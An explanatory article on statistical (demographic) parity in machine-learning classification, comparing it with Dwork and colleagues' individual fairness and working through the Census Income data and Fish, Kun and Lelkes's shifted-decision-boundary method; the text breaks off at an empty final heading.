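# Statistical parity in classification, and whether a learner can reach it without a measure of similarity between people

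## What does statistical parity require of a classifier?

Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or interview. A decision rule satisfies it when the same share of people inside and outside a protected group receive the favourable outcome. For example, a bank that lends to 30% of the men who apply must also lend to 30% of the women who apply. Researchers in the United States argued over numerical tests of this kind after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and computer scientists took them up again around 2010. By then, software that learns from past records had begun to make or help make many of these decisions.

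### Labels, scores and rates

A classifier is a function, usually written h, that takes a description x of a person and returns a label, either 1 for yes or −1 for no. A learning algorithm builds this function from training data, which are records of people who already have labels. For a loan, each record might hold an applicant's income, job and debts, and the label would be 1 if the applicant repaid the loan and −1 if not. The algorithm looks for a function that reproduces these labels and also correctly labels people outside the training data.

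Most learners first compute a number, the confidence score, and answer yes when it reaches a cut-off. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces a score between 0 and 1 and puts the cut-off at one half. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that this cut-off would give the fewest mistakes if the score were the true probability of a positive label and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A lender who fears a default more than a lost customer would set the cut-off higher.

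Label error is the share of people whose predicted label differs from their label in the data. Suppose those labels record the decisions of a hiring manager who held women to a higher standard than men. A classifier with no label error would hold later female applicants to the same higher standard. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, assume that the training labels are biased in this way, so only a biased classifier could match them perfectly.

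A protected group S is, in practice, a group that the law or some policy singles out. United States law recognises groups defined by race, sex, religion and disability status, among others. The base rate of S is the share of its members whose label in the data is positive, and its selection rate is the share that the classifier labels positive. The choice of classifier does not change base rates, and parity concerns only selection rates.

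### The parity gap

The parity gap of a classifier h is the selection rate outside S minus the selection rate inside it:

gap(h) = Pr[h(x) = 1 | x outside S] − Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in S]

Several papers, including one by Fish and colleagues, call this quantity "bias". A positive gap means members of S get the favourable outcome less often than other people, and a negative gap means they get it more often. Exact equality hardly ever occurs on real data, so the usual requirement is parity "up to ε", which means the gap must lie between −ε and ε for some small tolerance ε.

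The probabilities are for a person drawn at random from a population that somebody has to choose. If few members of S apply for loans because they expect to be refused, a bank can achieve parity among its applicants while lending to a much smaller share of S than of the rest of the town.

### The Census Income data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) is a file of 48,842 American survey records. It is the standard test case in this literature, where it is often called Census Income. Each record gives 14 attributes of one person, such as age, education, occupation, sex and native country. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. A prediction that someone does stands in for a favourable decision such as a loan, though the predictions have no effect on the people in the file.

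In the file, 30.38% of the 32,650 men and 10.93% of the 16,192 women have the positive label. With women as the protected group and the labels in place of h, the gap is 30.38 − 10.93 = 19.45 percentage points. About 3,150 more women would need a positive label for the women's base rate to match the men's.

Learners trained with no adjustment for fairness carry the gap in the labels into their predictions. Fish and colleagues trained three such learners on these data, and all three had a label error of about 15%. The parity gap was 16.9 points for a support vector machine, 18.6 for AdaBoost (a method that takes a weighted vote of many simple rules) and 19.7 for logistic regression. The gap for logistic regression is, if anything, slightly wider than the gap in the labels.

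The 19.45-point gap depends on where the dataset draws its income line, so it isn't a general fact about American pay. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the file to the 1994 Current Population Survey and found more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. Its $50,000 line sits at the 76th percentile of incomes overall and the 89th among women. When they rebuilt the data with actual incomes and moved the line from $6,000 up to $70,000, both the parity gap and the accuracy of a standard learner changed substantially. The high line also makes accuracy overstate how well classifiers serve women. A logistic regression labels 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall, but answering no for every woman would be right 89% of the time.

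### Differences, ratios and more than two outcomes

One can also compare two rates by their ratio. Women have the positive label 0.36 times as often as men (10.93% against 30.38%). The "80% rule" in United States hiring law uses such a ratio. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the rule is one-sided, since it counts a shortfall of the protected group but ignores an advantage.

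When selection is rare, the difference between two groups' selection rates can be small even though their ratio is far from one. If an employer hires 2% of the men and 1% of the women who apply, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is one half. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. On the Census labels, 69.62% of men and 89.07% of women have the negative label. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.78, which seems much closer to parity than the 0.36 for the positive label. The difference is 19.45 points for either label.

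Some decisions have more than two outcomes. A card company may show a visitor any of several offers, and then no single selection rate describes what it does. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define parity for this general case. Let P(a) be the share of S that gets outcome a, and Q(a) the share of everyone else that gets it. The total variation distance between the two groups is

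D(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all outcomes a of |P(a) − Q(a)|

and parity up to ε means that D is at most ε. With only two outcomes D equals the size of the parity gap, because every point that a group loses on yes it gains on no, and the factor of one half cancels the double counting.

Suppose the company has four offers, from best to worst. It shows them to 15%, 15%, 35% and 35% of S, and each of them to 25% of everyone else. The groups differ by ten points on each offer, but D is 20 points. D better reflects the disparity, because a member of S has a 30% chance of seeing one of the two best offers, while anyone else has a 50% chance. Dwork and colleagues state that, in general, when D is at most ε, the two groups' chances of landing in any set of outcomes differ by at most ε.

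### How little the condition rules out

A classifier that predicts a high income for anyone whose native country is India, and a low income for everyone else, achieves parity between the sexes at most tolerances anyone would be likely to set. Octavius (2022), in *Exploratory Data Analysis with census data*, tabulated the 32,561 records in the training part of the Census file, which cover 21,790 men and 10,771 women. Of these people, 7,841 have high incomes and 100 come from India, 89 of them men and 11 women. The classifier therefore selects 0.41% of the men and 0.10% of the women. Its parity gap is about 0.003, which is about sixty times smaller than the gap in the labels.

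The classifier predicts income about as badly as one that answers no to everybody, which has a label error of 24.1%. Its own label error is between 23.8% and 24.4%, depending on how many of the 100 are high earners. Even if all 100 earned more than $50,000, it would miss 7,741 of the 7,841 high earners.

Part of the trick is size. A classifier that selects hardly anyone cannot have a large gap, and had all 100 been men the gap would still have been under half a point. The ratio has no such blind spot:

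| | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels, all 48,842 records | 30.38% | 10.93% | 19.45 points | 0.36 |
| Indian-origin classifier, 32,561 training records | 0.41% | 0.10% | 0.31 points | 0.25 |

Measured by the ratio of selection rates, the silly classifier treats women worse than the labels do. It also lacks a second property that Dwork and colleagues attribute to parity, that a person's outcome gives no information about the person's group. Parity guarantees this when the gap in selection rates is exactly zero, because the people selected then have the same make-up as the population. If a small gap is allowed, the property can fail for rare outcomes. Men make up 67% of the training records and 89% of the people the classifier selects, so learning that a person was selected is decent evidence that the person is a man.

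Measuring parity by ratio would catch this classifier but miss others that are just as bad. A rule that selected everyone born on an odd day of the month would come very close to parity by either measure, though it would use no information about income. Selecting everyone gives a gap of exactly zero and a ratio of exactly one.

The formula for the gap uses only two facts about a person, whether they belong to S and the classifier's output for them. It doesn't use the label or any measure of merit. Parity constrains only two rates, so any way of filling the quota satisfies it. *Classification* gives the example of a company that selects applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in another, but hires at the same rate in both. The people hired carelessly do worse on the job, which creates a track record that seems to count against the second group. This can happen without malice, because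 a company that has mostly employed people from the first group will have more data about them and may be better at identifying the good applicants among them.

### A criterion that uses the labels

Hardt and colleagues proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which uses the labels. It requires the prediction to be independent of group membership among people who have the same label. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means that every group must have the same true positive rate (the share of people with a positive label who are selected) and the same false positive rate (the share of people with a negative label who are selected). A classifier that reproduced every Census label would satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both men and women, but would still have a parity gap of 19.45 points. Equalized odds always allows the perfect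 predictor, which parity rules out when base rates differ. A classifier can also satisfy equalized odds without being useful, for example by answering no to everybody. Equalized odds treats a positive label as a reason to select someone, so if the hiring manager's old verdicts were unfair to women, a classifier can match them, satisfy equalized odds and be unfair to women too. Parity does not depend on the labels, which is much of its appeal to anyone who distrusts them.

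### Parity when nobody ranks the individuals

Parity is therefore trivial to reach if nothing else matters. It is harder to reach while keeping label error low and choosing sensibly who gets the extra acceptances. If a classifier selects men and women at their Census base rates, about 3,150 more women must be accepted before the rates agree, and the definition doesn't specify which women. Fish and colleagues mention an obvious choice, the "most qualified" of the women the classifier rejected, but this requires a way to tell who is more qualified. Some earlier methods assumed a ranking of individuals, or a similarity metric, which is a function that gives the distance between any two people for the purpose of the decision. Others tried to learn a ranking from the same data whose labels are suspect.

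Fish and colleagues ask whether a learner can reach parity while keeping label error tolerable, without being given a metric or a ranking. They assume that the protected attribute should have no bearing on the label, and they set aside the argument that men's longer working hours explain part of the difference in income. They rely instead on the confidence score that their learners already compute. The score ranks people, but that ranking comes from the biased labels, so it is unclear how far to trust it to pick out the right 3,150 women.

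## How does it differ from treating similar people alike?

Statistical parity compares two groups but does not specify which of their members get the favourable outcome. Individual fairness compares people two at a time and requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a particular decision get similar chances of each outcome. Dwork and colleagues defined this idea mathematically in the same 2011 paper that defines parity for several outcomes, because they thought a classifier could satisfy parity and still treat individuals blatantly unfairly.

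### The Lipschitz condition

Their classifier, M, deals in chances. Given a person x, it returns a probability for each outcome, written Mx, and a random draw with these probabilities then settles what x gets. A similarity metric d supplies the distance d(x, y) between any two people. The distance is 0 if the decision should not distinguish them and near 1 if they have almost nothing relevant in common. M is individually fair when every pair of people satisfies

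D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One choice is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call an inequality of this form a Lipschitz condition.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants went to the same high school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. Suppose wealth should not count, so the metric puts them 0.01 apart. A system trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance and the poorer one 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

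The condition makes little sense without the random draw, because a classifier that always answers yes or no gives any two people chances that differ by either 0 or 1. With a cut-off on a test score, an applicant one point below the line has no chance of a place and an applicant one point above it is certain of one, though the two are nearly identical. If the classifier assigns chances instead, they can rise gradually from 0 to 1 as scores rise. The drawback is that two identical applicants may still get different results, since the condition governs only their chances.

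Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, describes a puzzle of Dwork's about such draws. An interviewer picks a letter of the alphabet at random and rejects everyone whose name begins with it. This seems fair, if arbitrary. Another interviewer always rejects people whose names begin with A. The puzzle is whether this is fair too, since the random draw could be said to have happened earlier, when Anna's parents named her. The Lipschitz condition separates the two cases, because Anna and an equally good Beth have the same chance before the first interviewer picks a letter, while Anna has no chance with the second.

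### Minimising loss under the condition

An individually fair classifier always exists, because giving everybody the same chances satisfies the condition. To find a useful one, Dwork and colleagues add a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the decision-maker of giving outcome a to person x. The task is then to choose the probabilities Mx(a) so as to

minimise the average over all x of [ the sum over outcomes a of Mx(a) × L(x, a) ]

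subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y

This is a linear program, because the loss is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities and each fairness condition amounts to a few linear inequalities. For a yes-or-no decision, there are two inequalities per pair of people, one to stop x's chance from exceeding y's by more than d(x, y) and one for the reverse. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but the number of pairs can still make this one hard to solve in practice. The 48,842 people in the Census file make about 1.2 billion pairs.

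For example, a lender might distinguish only two types of applicant, low and high, which the metric places 0.4 apart. A hundred applicants belong to the protected group S and a hundred to T, which stands for everyone outside S. In S, 80 are of the low type, and in T, 50 are. Accepting a low type or refusing a high type counts as one error. Without the Lipschitz condition, the lender would accept only the 70 high types. Under the condition, a high type's chance of acceptance can exceed a low type's by at most 0.4, and the program's solution is 0.4 for the high type and 0 for the low. Raising both chances equally would add more errors than it removed, because there are 130 low types and only 70 high ones. The lender now accepts 28 high types on average and wrongly refuses 42, or 21% of all applicants.

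The lender makes errors only because the metric puts the types 0.4 apart. If it had put them 1 apart, the lender could have continued to make no errors. But the metric doesn't determine the classifier. A second lender who specialised in risky borrowers could use the same metric and favour the low type.

### Who decides who is similar?

Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the loss function but would prefer that it not choose the similarity metric. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Ideally, the metric would capture the truth about who is similar, but they concede that in practice it will be society's best approximation. They consider justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

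"Fairness Through Awareness" gives examples of metrics already in use. Lenders have credit scores, and colleges combine grades with test results. A cardiology project called AALIM looks for past patients who resemble the present one, so that a physician can see what other physicians concluded. But AALIM did not supply the distances needed to treat similar people alike, and a credit score more naturally measures quality than similarity. According to the paper, machine learning should help measure distances between members of the same group, but comparing a member of S with a member of T may take human insight. Disputes about discrimination depend on these comparisons between groups. Later researchers have tried to learn the metric from data or from people's judgements.

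Better measurement would not remove the whole difficulty. "Treat like cases alike" goes back to Aristotle, and Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, repeats the old complaint that the maxim is empty until somebody specifies which similarities count. Fleisher gives the example of two universities. At one, the admissions system prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. At the other, the system adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and worse access to preparation. For each system, there is a similarity metric under which it is individually fair. We can distinguish them only if we have already judged which use of race is acceptable, so Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness. That seems right, but the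 condition is still useful to people who have made that judgement and want to hold a classifier to it.

A separate problem arises when a decision has several possible outcomes, because equally qualified people may want different ones (*Preference-Informed Fairness*, 2019). Forcing their chances of each outcome to match can then give members of a protected group outcomes they like less.

### Wrongs that parity permits

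Dwork and colleagues describe three cases in which parity holds but individuals still have a grievance, and they add a related case in an appendix.

The case called reduced utility involves no ill will. In the minority group S, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the majority the pattern is reversed. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but knows only the majority culture, recruits economists. It may hire from both groups at the same rate and still choose the less talented members of S. Hiding group membership from the organisation would not help, because the error comes from ignoring it.

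In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a harsher version of careless hiring in one group, an employer deliberately chooses unqualified members of S to point to their failures later. The paper also mentions firms that, under audit, apparently interview enough minority candidates but take less trouble to find the strongest. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, give the extreme case. Each of two groups has two qualified and two unqualified members. A classifier gets everyone in one group right and everyone in the other wrong, so it selects half of each.

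In subset targeting, a company shows an advertisement to equal shares of S and T, but chooses members of S who are likely to want the product and members of T who are very unlikely to. Nearly everyone who clicks then belongs to S, so the company learns who is in S even though exposure satisfied parity. More generally, parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser could satisfy parity for people with HIV and still single out those who have AIDS.

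In reverse tokenism, the case in the appendix, a bank refuses an excellent applicant from T so that, when a member of S complains of discrimination, it can point to someone better whom it also turned down. Kun (2015), in *One Definition of Algorithmic Fairness*, wonders how much such tricks would affect real learning algorithms, many of which hardly respond to a change in one person's label. But a bank could still refuse the token applicant by hand.

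Given a sound metric, the Lipschitz condition directly prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism. If one qualified applicant has a 0.9 chance of selection, anyone at a distance of 0.05 has at least a 0.85 chance, whichever group they belong to. Preventing reduced utility also requires the metric to place the engineers of S close to the financiers of T. A metric that compared people by field of study would make the organisation's mistake part of the fairness condition.

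Parity without the condition works better when decision-makers pursue their own interests, but not in every case. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that maximising utility under parity partly remedies the self-fulfilling prophecy, because it forces careful selection in every group. This holds for a lender who wants repayment and can judge S as well as T. It doesn't hold for an employer who wants to discredit S, or for the organisation that recruited economists, which was already trying to maximise utility.

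### Does parity hide who belongs to the group?

The Indian-origin classifier showed that a rare outcome can reveal a person's group even when the parity gap is small. The second part of Proposition 3.1 by Dwork and colleagues appears to rule this out. If parity holds up to ε, then among the people who receive a given outcome, the probabilities of being in S and in T should differ by at most ε.

As written, the statement is false. If S and T have 1,000 members each and selection rates of 1% and 2%, parity holds up to 0.01. But the classifier selects 10 people from S and 20 from T, so a selected person belongs to S with probability 1/3 and to T with probability 2/3, a difference of 1/3. For groups of equal size with selection rates a and b, this difference is |a − b| / (a + b). At these low rates, the parity gap would have to shrink to about 0.0003 to bring the difference down to 0.01.

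The inequality fails when the groups differ in size, even if parity is exact. If S is a tenth of the population and T is the rest, then a tenth of the people selected come from S and nine tenths from T, a difference of 0.8. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that under exact parity the outcome gives no information about membership. In this example, the odds that someone belonged to T were already nine to one before the selection.

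A measure based on ratios would do better. To compare two individuals, Dwork and colleagues offer the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities of the same outcome. By this measure, the groups above, with rates of 1% and 2%, are about 0.69 apart. If two equal-sized groups were within 0.01 of each other, then given any outcome, a person's probabilities of belonging to each group would differ by at most 0.005.

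### How large a parity gap can individual fairness allow?

The lender with two types of applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition and accepts 8% of S and 20% of T, a parity gap of 12 percentage points. By Theorem 3.3 of Dwork and colleagues, this is the largest gap an individually fair classifier can have for these groups and this metric.

The theorem uses the Earthmover distance. Each group is like a heap of earth with a total weight of 1, spread over the types of people in proportion to how many of its members are of each type. Moving earth from one type to another takes work equal to the weight moved times the distance between the types. The Earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one group's heap into the other's. S has 0.8 of its weight on the low type and T has 0.5, so a weight of 0.3 must move a distance of 0.4, and the Earthmover distance is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

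When no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest parity gap a Lipschitz classifier can have equals the Earthmover distance. Pairing each member of S with a member of T, of the same type where possible, shows why the gap can't be larger. In the example, 20 high types and 50 low types in S pair with their own type, and the remaining 30 low types in S must pair with high types in T. Partners of the same type have equal chances, and the chances in the 30 mismatched pairs differ by at most 0.4. The average difference over all 100 pairs is therefore at most 0.12.

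To show that some classifier reaches the bound, Dwork and colleagues write the search for the largest gap as a linear program. Its dual, a companion program with the same optimal value, is the search for the way to move the earth with the least work. The lender's classifier reaches the bound in the example because it gives the high type the full 0.4 of extra chance. A classifier that accepted everyone of the high type and 60% of the low type would also reach it, with selection rates of 68% and 80%. The cap on distances matters because chances cannot differ by more than 1. If the types were 2 apart, the Earthmover distance would be 0.6, but the gap could never exceed 0.3.

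If the two groups contain the same mix of types, the Earthmover distance is zero and individual fairness guarantees parity. Otherwise the metric has to make the distance small. Suppose a metric for the Census Income data set the distance between high and low earners to 1 and all other distances to 0. The Earthmover distance between men and women would be 0.1945, the same as the gap in the labels. To guarantee a parity gap below one percentage point, the metric would have to put high and low earners within about 0.05 of each other. A classifier could then be only about five percentage points more likely to predict high earnings for a high earner than for a low earner.

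### Demanding both at once

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the clash with two loan advertisements, one with better terms. Scaled to 1,000 people, their example has 100 people in group S and 900 in group T. Under the metric, which reflects something like credit score, people form two very tight clusters that are very far apart. The low cluster contains 90 members of S and 90 of T, and the high cluster contains 10 members of S and 810 of T.

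If the lender shows the better offer only to the high cluster, 10% of S and 90% of T see it. The Lipschitz condition allows this, but parity doesn't. If the classifier treats everyone in a cluster alike, the parity gap is 0.8 times the difference between the two clusters' chances of seeing the better offer. For the gap to be zero, the classifier must treat everyone the same, which satisfies both conditions but is of no use to the lender. Allowing a gap of five points lets the chances differ by only about six points. A third cluster, equally common in S and T, could get different treatment without affecting parity, but the lender still couldn't treat the original two differently.

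Dropping parity also creates a problem. A lender hostile to S could replace the worse offer with an insulting message that drives away everyone in the low cluster. It would lose 90% of S and only 10% of T. The lender would still be treating similar people alike, because everyone in the low cluster would get the same insult. Individual fairness therefore permits a wrong that parity would rule out, and neither condition can replace the other.

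### Fair affirmative action

For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose to keep parity, keep the Lipschitz condition within S and within T, and relax it between the groups. They call this fair affirmative action. The method first gives each member of S a weighted set of counterparts in T. Taken together, the weights must cover T evenly, and similar members of S must get similar weights. The method picks the assignment that meets these requirements with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts. It then runs the linear program on T alone, with the losses on S added in through the weights. Each member of S gets the weighted average of their counterparts' chances.

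In the two-type example, the best permitted assignment for S puts 82% of a high type's weight on high types in T, and 42% of a low type's. Matching high types in S only with high types in T is not permitted, because low types in S would then need 37.5% of their weight on high types for the weights to cover T. The two types' weights would differ by 0.625, which is more than the distance of 0.4 between the types. The linear program on T again gives high types a 0.4 chance of selection and low types a chance of 0. In S, high types get 0.82 × 0.4 = 32.8% and low types 0.42 × 0.4 = 16.8%, which makes the selection rate 20% in both groups.

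The table compares the lender's best classifier under different requirements. The label is the applicant's type, so the correct answer for a high type is yes.

| Demand on the classifier | Low type in S | High type in S | Low type in T | High type in T | Parity gap | Expected label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30 points | 0% |
| Individual fairness | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 12 points | 21% |
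| Individual fairness and parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35% |
| Fair affirmative action | 16.8% | 32.8% | 0% | 40% | 0 | 28.4% |
| Parity, with the Lipschitz condition only within groups | 12% | 52% | 0% | 40% | 0 | 24.6% |

Fair affirmative action does better than the full collapse, in which the lender refuses everyone, but it necessarily breaks the Lipschitz condition between groups. For example, a low type in S has a 16.8% chance of a loan, while a low type in T has none. Dwork and colleagues prove that each S member's worst violation against anyone in T, averaged over S, is at most the average distance between members of S and their counterparts in T. Here both averages are 0.1488. Surprisingly for affirmative action, high types in S do worse than high types in T, because the rule that similar members of S get similar weights ties some strong applicants in S to weak counterparts.

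The last row of the table comes from a simpler method, which imposes parity and drops the between-group conditions from the original program. For this lender, its label error is nearly four points lower than with counterparts. Dwork and colleagues still prefer counterparts because they do not trust the lender. Under the simpler method, a lender who wanted S to fail could accept a quarter of the low types in S and none of the high types, and still satisfy every condition. With counterparts, a lender who favours high types in T automatically favours them in S too.

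### Adjusting the metric instead

Another way to resolve the conflict is to change the distances between people. Dwork and colleagues note that one argument for affirmative action treats the original metric as wrong, because it misses potential that people had no chance to develop. On that view, one of the strongest members of S resembles one of the strongest members of T, even if their raw scores differ. Dwork and colleagues suggest looking for the metric closest to the original under which the two groups have a small Earthmover distance. Individual fairness under that metric would then imply parity or near parity.

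Binns builds on this idea to argue that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1600. If it believes that disadvantage explains the entire difference between the groups, it could equally well require parity. Binns thinks that apparent conflicts between the two measures are usually unstated disagreements about what caused the difference between the groups.

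This is persuasive about principles, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. The college must still find out by how many points adversity lowered scores, and a flat bonus produces parity only if the two groups' scores have the same distribution after the bonus. The adjusted metric also can't serve as independent evidence that parity is fair, because the college used the case for parity to construct it.

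Xu and Strohmer describe a choice between absolute and relative similarity. Absolute similarity compares people by their position in the whole population, and relative similarity by their position within their own group. They study predicted scores, such as a student's future grade average, and ask which adjustment achieves parity while changing the predictions least, as measured by squared error. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the best adjustment averages the two groups' predictions at each percentile. For example, if the median man has a prediction of 3.0 and the median woman 3.4, both get 3.2.

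A man and a woman who both started at 3.2 are at distance zero. If the two distributions have the same shape, his prediction rises to 3.4 and hers falls to 3.0. Their outcomes now differ by 0.4, so no Lipschitz condition can hold, however large a multiple of the distance it allows. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, this happens whenever the original predictions did not already satisfy parity. It also happens at every optimal compromise that removes only part of the disparity. A looser form of individual fairness, which requires only that people within some distance get outcomes within some tolerance, can be compatible with parity.

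A large practical advantage of relative similarity is that nobody has to specify how similar a given man is to a given woman. A decision-maker only needs to rank people within each group, and a trained classifier's confidence scores already provide that ranking.

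## How can a learner equalise rates without a metric or ranking?

Parity alone is trivial to reach, so we have to judge a method for closing the gap by its label error. On the Census labels, tossing a fair coin for each person reaches parity with an error of 50%, and answering no to everybody reaches it with an error of 23.9%. The learners that Fish and colleagues trained without adjustment had errors of about 15%, so a method is interesting only if its error is well under 23.9%.

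### Three places to intervene

Researchers sort these methods by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data and then trains an ordinary learner on them. In-processing changes the learner, for example by making it minimise the sum of label error and the parity gap. Post-processing trains an ordinary learner on the original data and then changes some of the classifier's answers.

Pre-processing works with any learner, as Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi point out in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025). But a disparity can remain afterwards, as Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban note in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024). In-processing targets the gap in rates directly, but the gap is awkward to minimise because it jumps when somebody crosses the cut-off and otherwise stays flat, whereas many learners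 improve by taking small steps down a smooth slope.

Fish and colleagues' main method, the shifted decision boundary (SDB), is a form of post-processing. They compared it with three simple baselines, one from each class of method.

### Shifting the cut-off

SDB needs a signed confidence score, conf(x), which is positive when the classifier predicts yes for person x and negative when it predicts no. The further the score is from zero, the more confident the classifier is. Each of the three learners computes this score differently.

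AdaBoost trains simple rules one after another, and after each round it gives more weight to the records that the latest rule got wrong. Fish and colleagues ran 20 rounds and used decision stumps, rules that ask one question about one attribute. Each rule h_t votes 1 or −1 and has a weight α_t, which is larger for more accurate rules. The confidence score is the weighted average of the votes:

conf(x) = [α₁h₁(x) + … + α₂₀h₂₀(x)] / [α₁ + … + α₂₀]

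It equals 1 or −1 when the rules are unanimous and is near 0 when they are split. A support vector machine separates the positive from the negative examples with a flat boundary, usually after mapping the data into a space with many more dimensions, and leaves as much room on each side as it can. Its score is a person's distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. For logistic regression, subtracting one half from the usual score gives a signed score.

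SDB then chooses a shift λ and applies two cut-offs:

- accept a member of S when conf(x) ≥ −λ
- accept anyone else when conf(x) ≥ 0

Suppose AdaBoost had only three rules, with weights 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The heaviest rule votes no on an applicant and the other two vote yes, so the score is −0.55 + 0.30 + 0.15 = −0.10, and the unadjusted classifier refuses her. With λ = 0.12, SDB accepts her if she belongs to S, but would still refuse a man with the same score.

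As λ grows from zero, the selection rate in S can only rise, while the rate outside S stays the same. The parity gap therefore shrinks steadily and eventually turns negative. Among the values of λ that keep the gap between −ε and ε, SDB picks the one with the lowest label error. In effect, it accepts refused members of S in order of score, highest first, until the rates match. In their experiments, Fish and colleagues chose the λ that gave exact parity on the training data. Since λ plays no part in training, a user can adjust λ for a different tolerance without retraining the classifier.

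### Why it is cheap to change uncertain answers

Suppose 45 of 100 refusals are wrong according to the recorded labels. Turning all 100 into acceptances corrects 45 errors and creates 55, so the number of errors rises by only 10. If only 5 of the refusals had been wrong, it would have risen by 90. A method that must overturn a fixed number of refusals should therefore overturn those most likely to be wrong.

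Fish and colleagues looked for them among the low scores, using margin theory. The margin of a labelled example is y × conf(x), where y is the label, 1 or −1. It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size measures how confident the classifier was. When they plotted AdaBoost's scores on the Census data, the wrong answers clustered around zero, and the vast majority of women scored below zero.

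A theorem that Schapire, Freund and colleagues proved in 1998 links margins to errors on new people. It covers any classifier that takes a weighted vote of simple rules. For every θ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new people ≤ share of the training sample with margin at most θ + err(m)

Here m is the number of training records, and err(m) is of the order of

(1/√m) × √( d log²(m/d)/θ² + log(1/δ) )

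where d measures how flexible the simple rules are. A voting classifier that is right by a clear margin on most of a large sample will therefore also be right about most new people.

Theorem 2.1 of Fish and colleagues extends this bound to AdaBoost after SDB. Apart from borderline cases, the error on new people is at most the sum of three terms:

1. the share of the training sample who belong to S, have a score between −λ and −θ, and have a negative label
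2. the share of the sample who fall outside that range of scores in S and have a margin of at most θ
3. a version of err, for the smaller samples that result from splitting the data

The first term counts the fairly confident refusals that SDB overturns against the recorded label. When λ is smaller than θ, there are none, and the first two terms add up to what they were before the shift, because the original bound already counts everyone whose score is within θ of zero as an error. When λ is larger than θ, the bound rises with the number of confident refusals that SDB overturns.

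The theorem is better at explaining why SDB works than at predicting its results. With 30,000 training records, θ = 0.1 and d = 2, the original err(m) is about 0.8 if we set its unknown constant to 1, while Fish and colleagues measured errors of around 0.18 on the Census data. The third term is also the larger of two values of err, one for the overturned refusals and one for everybody else. If SDB overturns only a few dozen confident refusals, this term becomes very large, even though so few people could hardly affect the overall error. The theorem doesn't cover support vector machines or logistic regression, and it doesn't guarantee parity among new people.

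### Closing the gap at random

Random relabelling is the post-processing baseline. It leaves every acceptance alone and turns each refusal in S into an acceptance with the same probability p. If r is the selection rate outside S and s the rate inside, the new rate inside is s + p(1 − s). Setting this equal to r gives

p = (r − s) / (1 − s)

If a classifier selected men and women at their Census base rates, p would be (0.3038 − 0.1093) / (1 − 0.1093), or about 0.218. Promotion does not depend on the score, so a woman whom all 20 rules vote against is as likely to be promoted as one who narrowly missed the cut-off.

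Random massaging, the pre-processing baseline, does the same thing to the training labels. It turns negative labels in S into positive ones with the probability that removes the gap in the data, here 0.218, and then trains the learner as usual. Among women whose true chance of a positive label is q, the share of positive labels after massaging is q + 0.218(1 − q), which exceeds one half when q exceeds about 0.36. A learner that estimated these chances well and took sex into account would therefore accept women with q above 0.36 and men with q above 0.5. Random massaging thus approximates a lower cut-off for women rather than favouring them at random, but nobody chooses the size of the shift to equalise selection rates. Women with low q stay below the cut-off even though massaging has turned about a fifth of their negative labels positive, so parity in the training labels does not guarantee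 parity in the predictions.

The in-processing baseline, fair weak learning, changes only how AdaBoost chooses a stump in each round, picking the one with the smallest sum of label error and parity gap. However, a vote of fair rules can be unfair. For example, suppose three rules with equal weights each accept a third of each group. Outside S, all three accept the same people, so the majority vote accepts a third. In S, they accept three different thirds, so nobody gets more than one vote and the majority vote accepts no one. The combined classifier therefore has a parity gap of 33 points, even though each rule has a gap of zero.

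### Earlier methods that rank or re-encode people

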